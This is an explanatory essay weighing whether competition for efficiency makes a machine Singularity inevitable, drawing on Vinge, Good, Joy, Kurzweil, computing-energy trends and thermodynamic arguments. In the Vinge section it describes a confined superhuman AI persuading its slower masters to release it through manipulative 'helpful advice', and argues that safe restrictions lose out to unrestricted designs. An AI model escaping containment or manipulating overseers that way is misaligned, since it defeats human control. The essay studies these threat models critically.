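# Does the drive for efficiency make a technological Singularity inevitable, and can it be stopped or slowed?

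## The claim and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological progress. People who expect it think progress would then become so fast and unfamiliar that earlier models of the future would stop working. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Many proponents also believe the Singularity is inevitable. They argue that firms, armies and governments all gain from more efficient machines, that each gain brings the next machine closer, and that anyone who refuses to take part gives rivals an advantage. Someone who believes this has little reason to work for bans, pauses or treaties, and some reason to try to reach the Singularity first.

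### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, such as by growing without limit. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician, who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence and does not date it or make clear who used the word. Just before this sentence, which later writers cite as the origin of the term, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its curiosity about science might cease. Progress could then stop because people had come to want other things.

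The British mathematician I. J. Good added intelligent machines to the idea, which Ulam's sentence does not mention. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000, but nobody did. He also wanted it built, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But his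 inference about the explosion assumes that the first such machine already exists, so it gives no reason why anyone must build one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, supplied that reason at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which by itself would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He explained the speed-up by comparing humans with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between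 themselves and humans, and could create still more intelligent machines in still less time.

Vinge saw four routes to this point: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, so he estimated a date from hardware's steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of 2026 the later date has not passed.

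Later writers use "Singularity" more loosely. LessWrong's *Singularity*, a wiki entry from an online forum on AI and rationality, reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divides them into three schools. One follows the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological change grows at least exponentially. Another follows Vinge and stresses that people cannot predict minds cleverer than their own. The third follows Good and stresses machines that improve themselves. Evidence for one of these ideas need not support the others. For example, computing could keep getting exponentially cheaper for decades without producing a machine that outthinks its designers, which the inevitability argument requires.

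### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such an advance by law or custom only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it.

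Vinge applied the same reasoning to a compromise proposed by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of individual atoms). Drexler had suggested that people could build superhuman machines and confine them, either physically or with built-in rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find some "helpful advice" to give their masters that led to release. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. Competitive pressure, the loss an actor expects if it forgoes what its rivals adopt, is supposed to defeat both the ban and the safer design.

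This argument is weakest in its step from one government to all of them. If one country abstains, its rivals gain. But if every government were in deadly fear, each would also have a reason to want a common ban, and Vinge asserts without argument that work would go on regardless. A defender could fairly reply that frightened governments might still suspect each other of cheating. The conclusion would then depend on how well governments can check on one another, which differs from one technology to the next.

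Vinge attached two qualifications that people who quote his "it will" tend to leave out. The first is the "if", because a Singularity might not be possible. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the practicality of thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computation a brain performs. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while most participants accepted an estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the Singularity failed to happen, engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the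 world would have very powerful computers in which nothing "woke up". He thought people might remember this period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

His other qualification was that humans can influence the form the event takes. Even the largest avalanche starts from small things, he wrote, and humans, as the initiators, are free to set initial conditions that make some outcomes less harmful than others. He urged more work on what he called intelligence amplification, meaning networks, interfaces and teams of people and computers. He thought this was a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone. In a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had hoped to find this route clearly safer but had not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", since humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

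### Two older sources: Butler and Ellul

The idea that useful machines might displace their makers without anyone intending it is much older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler proposed it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its common ancestor and the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Because machines do not breed, he replaced natural selection with selection for usefulness to people. In his account, owners want machines that regulate themselves, engineers build them, and humanity gradually creates its own successor.

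Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he replied, that proved human servitude had already begun. It is unclear how serious Butler was, since the letter discusses courtship between steam engines and he later developed its ideas in a satirical novel, *Erewhon*. Vinge argued that people cannot stop because they fear their rivals, but Butler thought it was too late because they already depended on machines, a problem that even a world with a single government would face.

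The French sociologist Jacques Ellul put efficiency at the center of his account of modern society in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used the word "technique" for all the methods that people arrive at by reason and that are the most efficient available at the time, in every field from factory work to administration and propaganda. Ellul argued that once people can measure which method yields more for less, they no longer really choose between methods but adopt the most efficient one. Those who prefer a slower method for other reasons, he argued, fall behind those who do not. His argument did not involve superhuman machines.

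### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

The dispute over whether anyone could stop technological development reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had required large installations, and nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information. Knowledge alone might be enough to use the new technologies, which companies were developing under strong commercial pressure. Joy expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

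Joy's remedy was "relinquishment". Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, quotes his definition of it as "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". His precedent was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but it was never adopted, and in 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. Joy saw this as an opportunity lost through politics and distrust, though a sceptic could just as well see it as a failed trial of relinquishment.

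Kurzweil (2000) replied in October in *Promise and Peril*. He accepted that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, and said he often defended Joy on that point against critics, but he rejected relinquishing whole fields. He argued that people with cancer would lose treatments, and that nanotechnology had no central programme to close because it came out of a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology. He also wrote that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on the expertise. The futurist Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, where he pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons and called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn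 into a dystopia.

Kurzweil's argument that stopping would be economic suicide applies to a country that stops alone, because it would fall behind competitors that continue. The argument is much weaker against a ban that binds every competitor. His argument that the work would go underground does apply to a general ban, but only where small groups can operate in secret. It is persuasive for a pathogen that a college laboratory could make, but weak for anything that needs a large, visible plant.

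Kurzweil also supported some restraint, despite his talk of economic suicide. He endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He also favoured a design in which replicating devices must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad an area of technology people can and should give up.

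### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers lays out the whole case in order. Put together from their parts, it runs as follows:

1. Competition rewards efficiency: whoever gets more useful results from the same resources gains profit, power or security.
2. These rewards select technologies regardless of intentions. The more efficient ones spread, even if nobody wants the long-run result.
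3. The path of such improvements leads to machines that can improve themselves, and so to the Singularity.
4. No one can hold out. Those who abstain lose to those who do not, and agreements to abstain together fail.

Ellul is the clearest source for the first premise, and Butler for the second. I. J. Good explains why self-improving machines would matter so much, and Vinge argues for the fourth premise.

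Some of the premises could be true and others false. Selection favours whatever gives an advantage at the next step, but showing that a series of such steps ends in a machine that redesigns itself takes a separate argument. In Vinge's golden age, the first two premises are true and every competitor pushes as hard as it can, but the third premise is false. The fourth premise combines two claims of very different strength: that abstaining alone puts a competitor at a disadvantage, and that abstaining together is impossible. The first is often plainly true, but it does not establish the second, which is a claim about politics and inspection.

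### Four conclusions that people run together

"Inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- The arrival claim: the Singularity will happen at some time unless civilisation collapses first.
- The no-stopping claim: no actor or agreement can prevent it permanently.
- The no-slowing claim: no actor or agreement can delay it by a useful amount.
- The fixed-form claim: people cannot choose which kind of advanced technology arrives, only who builds it.

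A prediction that something will happen does not imply that nobody could prevent it. Joy's account of the atomic bomb shows the difference. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for the project, and some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but it continued. An observer in the summer of 1945 could have forecast correctly that the United States would drop the bomb. Yet the physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Joy quotes, later said the country did so just because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". If Dyson was right, people could have refused, and the observer would have been wrong to call the bombing inevitable. The claim that the Singularity will arrive can likewise be true because people will not stop, even though they could.

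People may be able to delay a technology even if they cannot stop it for good. Maas reports that sawyers in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread, mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. The mills eventually arrived, so the case shows that a technology can be delayed without being stopped permanently. It is a poor guide to how long a delay in AI might last, because no military rival was pressing England to adopt sawmills. If nobody can achieve even a useful delay, however, then nobody can stop a technology permanently.

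The fixed-form claim, which the AI company Mechanize has defended in a recent essay, also needs its own support. Even if nothing could have held back the motor car, that would not have settled what would power it. According to Maas, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and they lost it partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Range and price surely mattered too. Vinge thought the Singularity was unstoppable but did not hold the fixed-form claim. He listed four routes to the Singularity and urged his readers to work on the ones that kept humans involved.

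## How cheaper computation leads to more computation

The argument that a Singularity is inevitable starts from the premise that competition rewards efficiency, and computing is the clearest case. When engineers reduce the energy an operation needs, computation gets cheaper. People then use it for things that used to cost too much, and the income pays for the next generation of chips. Each improvement seems to lead to another without anyone planning the outcome. How long this can continue depends on how much further efficiency can rise and whether demand grows fast enough to pay for the improvements.

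### Koomey's law and its slowdown

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, compared computers from 1946 to 2009, starting with the vacuum-tube machine ENIAC. For each machine, they divided the number of operations it could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The number of operations per unit of electricity doubled every 1.57 years, so the energy needed for each operation halved in the same time. This trend became known as Koomey's law.

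Energy efficiency was largely a by-product of shrinking transistors to make them cheaper and faster. Manufacturers also had to cut the power each transistor used, because closely packed transistors would otherwise have produced unmanageable heat. Batteries improved much more slowly than chips, so laptops and mobile phones became practical only because chips needed less and less energy. Koomey and colleagues call mobile computing "in some sense" the inevitable result of this trend.

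Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became partly a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers measured their own pace against it. Steady growth can therefore reflect a target that an industry chose and paid to meet, and does not by itself show that the process was beyond anyone's control.

The pace later slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that his re-examination of the data showed efficiency doubling every 2.6 years after 2000. He attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so fitting more of them into the same area of chip didn't increase its power use. Supercomputers have improved at a similar rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient one performed 4.5 billion operations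 per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.39 billion in 2023, a doubling roughly every 2.6 years.

AI chips have done somewhat better. The research institute Epoch AI found that their energy efficiency doubled about every two years (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates nearly the same rate, with the energy per operation falling by about 31% a year for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Its figures for three Nvidia chips suggest a recent slowdown here too. A trillion operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 (2016), 1.28 on the A100 (2020) and 0.44 on the B200 (2024), so energy per operation fell elevenfold in the first four years and less than threefold in the next four.

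Energy use per operation falls faster, by about 42% a year, when each chip is measured at the lowest precision it supports. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy, and AI models still work surprisingly well with the lower accuracy. But designers who have already gone from 16 bits to four have few bits left to remove.

### The Landauer limit

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. If the cell's two states are equally likely, its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to zero whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state and reduces the cell's entropy to zero.

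The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell loses. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. It follows that Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

The B200 uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Comparing this with the minimum requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps a 16-bit result turns 32 bits into 16, so it erases at least 16 bits if all inputs are equally likely. If it erases only those 16, the chip uses about ten million times the minimum. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results. If an operation erased 4,800 bits, one for each transistor in a rough estimate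 of a 16-bit multiplier, the chip would use about thirty thousand times the minimum.

*Energetics of the brain and AI*, from the website of the futurist Anders Sandberg, extrapolates the original form of Koomey's law and reaches the Landauer limit around 2048. If energy per operation instead fell by 31% a year from the B200's level, closing a ten-million-fold gap would take until the late 2060s. Ordinary chips will probably stop improving long before then.

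### The nearer limit of ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where that point lies. CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips from silicon transistors. Their model divides the energy of one operation between switching transistors and charging the wires that connect them:

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × W × V²)

Here Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a unit length of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, W is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Even the lowest value of Q in the paper is about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor must hold its bit reliably against random thermal motion. (The paper gives the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2,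 but this error does not affect the range it uses.) Wires matter because their capacitance per unit length has barely changed in fifteen years, even as transistors shrank.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and repeatedly drew values from those ranges. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get the figure for 16-bit numbers. That figure was about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement would end before that point.

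The B200 has since improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.6, which leaves room for a further factor of roughly 130. If energy per operation keeps falling by 31% a year, ordinary chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2037. One standard deviation in the model is a factor of five either way, which moves the date to about 2033 or 2041. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a later paper on AI's energy use, predicts that energy use will rise more directly with the amount of computation as hardware nears its physical limits.

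Reversible computing could change this, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A circuit whose input can always be reconstructed from its output erases nothing, so it has no such minimum energy use. In practice, engineers would have to charge and discharge its transistors slowly and recover the energy that today's chips release as heat. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate because the hardware would need substantial redesign. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, some erasure would remain, since a computer must still correct errors and prepare fresh memory. Slower switching would also require more chips to do the same work in the same time, which is uneconomical while chips cost much more than the electricity they use.

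Some people have also cited energy use to argue that machines as capable as people are far off. The physicist Lawrence Krauss calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, and that computers would need about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. *Energetics of the brain and AI* replies that Krauss assumed more computation than most estimates of the brain require, and that a machine need not perform a task the way a brain does. For example, a computer can sort a thousand items in memory almost instantly, while a person might take an hour. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is less than a three-hundredth of Krauss's figure for one machine. Limits on chip efficiency therefore do not rule out machines that surpass people, though they may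 make such machines expensive to run.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the rise in use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the rise is larger than the saving, as it was with coal, they call it the Jevons paradox.

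A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose the price of an operation is proportional to the energy it takes, e. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The number of operations people buy then varies as e^(−ε), and total energy use varies as

e × e^(−ε) = e^(1−ε)

If engineers halve e and ε is 0.5, people use 1.41 times as much computation and total energy falls to 0.71 of its old level. If ε is 1.5, they use 2.83 times as much and total energy rises to 1.41 times its old level. If ε is exactly 1, they use twice as much and total energy stays the same.

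Computation increases in all of these cases, but the inevitability argument also requires the income from those uses to pay for the next improvement. Total spending is price times quantity, and in this model it too varies as e^(1−ε). If the elasticity is below 1, cheaper computation shrinks the industry's income and leaves less money for the next chip. The loop can finance itself only where demand is elastic enough to produce the Jevons paradox.

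The model's weakest assumption is that the price of computation falls in proportion to its energy use. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. If the chip's price stayed the same, halving its energy use would lower the total cost by about 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the amount of computation would rise by only about 8%, and total energy consumption would fall by almost half.

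The model still fits past experience fairly well, because chips became cheaper at about the same rate as they became more efficient. Zheng and colleagues find that the price of computing capacity fell by about 30% a year, and the energy it uses by 31%. Smaller transistors helped with both. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, though in spurts. So cheaper chips have driven the loop more than lower electricity bills have.

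*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar, because it is hard to secure enough power for new data centres. A data centre with a fixed grid connection can do more computation only if its chips or software become more energy-efficient.

### What data centres show

Rising efficiency does not always lead to a large rise in electricity use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that from 2015 to 2022 the workload of the world's data centres rose by 340%, but their energy use rose by only 20–70%. Energy per unit of work fell by at least 60%, which offset most of the growth in workload.

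The AI boom made data centres' electricity use grow faster. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh, up 17%. Global electricity demand grew by 3% that year, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50%, even though better hardware and software had been cutting the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year.

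If the tasks had stayed the same, these numbers would imply that AI data centres did about fifteen times as much work as the year before. In the formula above, they correspond to an elasticity of about 1.2, just over the threshold for the Jevons paradox. But the tasks changed, so this figure doesn't measure how people respond to price. The IEA reports that generating video or running multi-step AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Many users came because the models could do more, and might not have wanted the older ones at any price. AI companies also use much of their computing power for training and experiments, which no customer buys directly.

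Research on AI and the Jevons paradox has not settled the size of the effect. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an elasticity above 1 as empirical confirmation of the paradox. The test was a simulation in which the price of AI halved, so the result depends on how the simulated buyers behave. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes indirect effects that would not appear in data on electricity use in data centres, such as the owner of a household robot spending the time it saves on travel.

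*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which concerns the use of AI to check work inside organisations, warns against treating the analogy as a law. In one of its examples, a firm that used to check 10% of its transactions can now afford to check them all. Its use of AI checking would rise tenfold, but a further fall in price would not increase it again because every transaction would already be checked. Elasticity can be high for a while and then drop, unless people keep finding new uses. Other costs can also limit demand. If a person still has to take responsibility for each important decision, cheaper machine judgement removes only part of the expense.

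People have so far kept finding new uses for computation, and the evidence strongly suggests that investment will continue. But efficiency accounts for only part of the growth in computation. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the rest came from companies spending more.

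### Capital, chips and grid connections

The extra money comes partly from investors who expect future profits. The IEA reports that capital expenditure by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. Data-centre projects have become too large for these companies to finance from their own balance sheets, so the companies increasingly depend on capital markets. Revenue at the major model providers has grown about fivefold in a year. Even so, investors are paying for much of the next generation before its users do, and could stop if they lost confidence in the returns.

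Data centres also face shortages that more spending cannot immediately fix. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025, which strained manufacturers. Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) points out that they cluster in a few places. A local grid can therefore run short of power even when global supply is ample. Because of these bottlenecks, the IEA has kept its central projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 at about 950 TWh, close to its 2025 projection, despite the surge in investment.

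Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. But in the United States, only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects have begun clearing land or building. To run reliably, these plants need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre demands. Small nuclear reactors are slower still. In the full IEA report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) do not expect the first ones planned for data centres until around 2030.

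Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the United States will probably meet the demand anyway. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. Data centres could also use less electricity at peak times. If this reduced their annual consumption by just 0.25%, the American grid would have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for them, although operators would first have to solve difficult technical problems. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the shortages have clearly not stopped construction.

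High prices give suppliers a reason to build more turbines, transformers and memory factories, so these shortages are more likely to delay growth in computing by some years than to limit it permanently. They are therefore unlikely to prevent the Singularity for good, but they are evidence that its approach can be slowed. Governments can also withhold grid connections deliberately. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Developers can respond by building in another state or generating their own power, so the effect on the world's total computing power may be small. A pause covering many jurisdictions would be harder to avoid, since a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

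## Whether physics favours ever more capable machines

Grid connections, chip supplies and investors' confidence all affect how fast computing grows, and people have some control over each of them. In a stronger version of the inevitability argument, these are details, because physical law itself pushes matter towards forms that capture more energy or use it better, and this process leads to intelligent machines. If so, a treaty to stop AI would be an attempt to defy thermodynamics. People who argue this way draw on the biophysicist Alfred Lotka, the futurist John Smart and the physicist Jeremy England, who made three quite different claims.

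### Lotka and the struggle for energy

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), Lotka started from a remark by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that living things compete for available energy, meaning energy that can do work. Lotka argued that natural selection favours species that capture this energy and direct it to their own preservation. At first a better-equipped species diverts energy from its rivals. But where some energy is unused, a species that can tap it increases the total flow through living things. The flow can also rise without more living matter, if that matter circulates faster. If American farmers could double the rate at which crops grew and harvest twice a year, Lotka wrote, the same fields would feed twice as many people, although the average weight of the standing crops would be unchanged.

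He concluded that selection tends to maximise the flow of energy "so far as compatible with the constraints" on the system. Humanity had sped up the circulation of matter more than any other species, and he thought it had probably been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature".

Lotka warned against inferring directly that evolution maximises the energy flow, because selection can act only on variants that exist. He thought it only probable that suitable organisms would appear sooner or later. He also admitted that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the principle to politics, because a law banning the use of an energy source could also count as a constraint.

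In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a modern introduction to Lotka's paper, Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". But the idea also needs a biological premise, that organisms which obtain more energy leave more descendants. Lotka did not think physics was enough. In a companion paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, he wrote that the two fundamental laws of thermodynamics rule out certain events but "do not tell us what does happen". He wanted to use natural selection to explain that.

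### Maximum power is not maximum efficiency

The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed Lotka's idea in 1955. According to *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023), Odum had wondered why photosynthesis was so inefficient. He and Pinkerton explained this by a trade-off between efficiency and speed, which they illustrated with a pulley on which a heavy basket descends and lifts a lighter one. If the two weights are nearly equal, most of the energy goes into lifting the load, but the load rises very slowly. If the load is much lighter, it rises quickly, but most of the energy turns into heat when the heavy basket hits the ground. Useful work per second peaks in between, at an efficiency they put at about 50%. Odum later proposed that the systems that prevail are those that run near this peak, and called this the maximum power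 principle.

An electric circuit shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose a battery with voltage V and internal resistance r drives a device with resistance R. The current is V/(R + r). The device receives a share η = R/(R + r) of the energy released, which is the efficiency, and the rest heats the battery. The power delivered to the device is

P = V²R/(R + r)² = (V²/r) × η(1 − η)

Useful power peaks at η = 0.5, where η(1 − η) is 0.25. At η = 0.9 it is 0.09, so the device gets only 36% of the peak power. Moving from 90% efficiency to 50% delivers 2.8 times as much useful power but drains the battery five times as fast. "Nature favours efficiency" and "nature favours power" are therefore different claims, because the same machine must be run differently to maximise each.

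Lotka thought the better strategy depended on the energy supply. When energy is limited, the organism that uses it most efficiently has the advantage. Efficiency still helps when there is untapped energy, but if two species are equally efficient, the one better at finding new sources wins. Both situations occur in computing, depending on whether developers can get more power.

The 50% figure holds only where speed is proportional to the excess force, as current is to voltage. If friction is negligible and the baskets start from rest, the pulley does the most useful work per second at about 62% efficiency. A better machine can also improve both power and efficiency, since reducing r in the formula raises the power delivered at every level of efficiency. Much technical progress is of this kind. Engineers can use the trade-off to decide how to run a given machine, but not to predict which machines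 people will invent.

Odum also applied his principle to societies, where it resembles Vinge's argument against bans. He thought that while fossil fuels were abundant, a society that chose to burn less might be more efficient but would be overtaken by those that burned more. In the 1960s he therefore believed that the United States should not drop out of this competition, although many people, including his own graduate students, wanted to cut back industry to reduce pollution. Near the end of his life, in *A Prosperous Way Down*, he argued that under the same principle, selection would favour more efficient societies once those fuels ran short. He thought people who acted in line with the principle would have an advantage over time, but he did not think human actions were determined.

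Hall and McWhirter are sympathetic to the principle but acknowledge that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said a direct test might be impossible. They describe one later attempt in Puerto Rico's Luquillo forest, where researchers correctly predicted that net photosynthesis, a forest's gain minus what it uses in respiration, would peak at middle elevations. But heat speeds up respiration lower down and cloud blocks sunlight higher up, which already explains the peak, so the result is only weak evidence that selection favours maximum power.

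### Smart's developing universe

John Smart measures progress by efficiency and density rather than by the total flow of energy. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which he founded, defines his term "STEM compression" as increasing density and efficiency in the use of space, time, energy and matter. For example, a new chip shows STEM compression if it does the same calculation as an old one in less space and time, with less energy and material. According to *The Transcension Hypothesis*, an IEET article about his theory, Smart rejects the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command, and prefers the cosmologist John Barrow's scale, which ranks them by how small an object they can engineer.

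Smart thinks this acceleration is a form of development, like the growth of an embryo, in which chance affects the details but the general stages come in a predictable order. According to a profile on organism.earth, he thinks the universe may behave like a growing organism, combining random evolution with guided development. In his transcension hypothesis, first set out in 2002, advanced civilisations turn to ever smaller and denser computers, perhaps ending in something like a black hole. They stop broadcasting, which would explain why nobody has detected them. The abstract of his 2012 paper, quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), applies this process to "all sufficiently advanced civilizations".

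Computer chips are good evidence for STEM compression in computing, at least until they approach the limits that Landauer and others identified. The evidence that the process is universal is much weaker. Biologists can predict an embryo's next stage because they have watched many embryos grow, but nobody has watched a second technological civilisation. Space would be just as silent if there were no other civilisations within range.

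Smart's forecast that intelligence will withdraw into tiny computers also conflicts with that of effective accelerationists, who argue from physics that it will spread to the stars in search of more energy. The two forecasts cannot both follow from physics.

### What England showed

Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how much heat something must release when it copies itself. The basic laws governing atoms work equally well forwards and backwards in time, but a process that releases heat is far less likely to run backwards. From this, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat:

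⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/P)

For a dividing bacterium, ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released, T is the temperature, and ΔS is the change in entropy of the bacterium and the food and gas around it, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. P is the probability that two bacteria would turn back into one bacterium and its food in the time a division takes. England estimated P from the chance that all 1.6 billion chemical bonds holding a cell's proteins together would break, when each typically lasts 600 years. He concluded that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat.

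The limit can rule out some kinds of copying. England calculated that an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is much more durable, so its reverse reaction is less likely and its minimum is 16 kilocalories per mole, too much for it to copy itself that fast using the same reaction. But England described his result as "simply a precise statement of the Second Law", and a minimum energy release does not show that matter will organise itself to release that energy.

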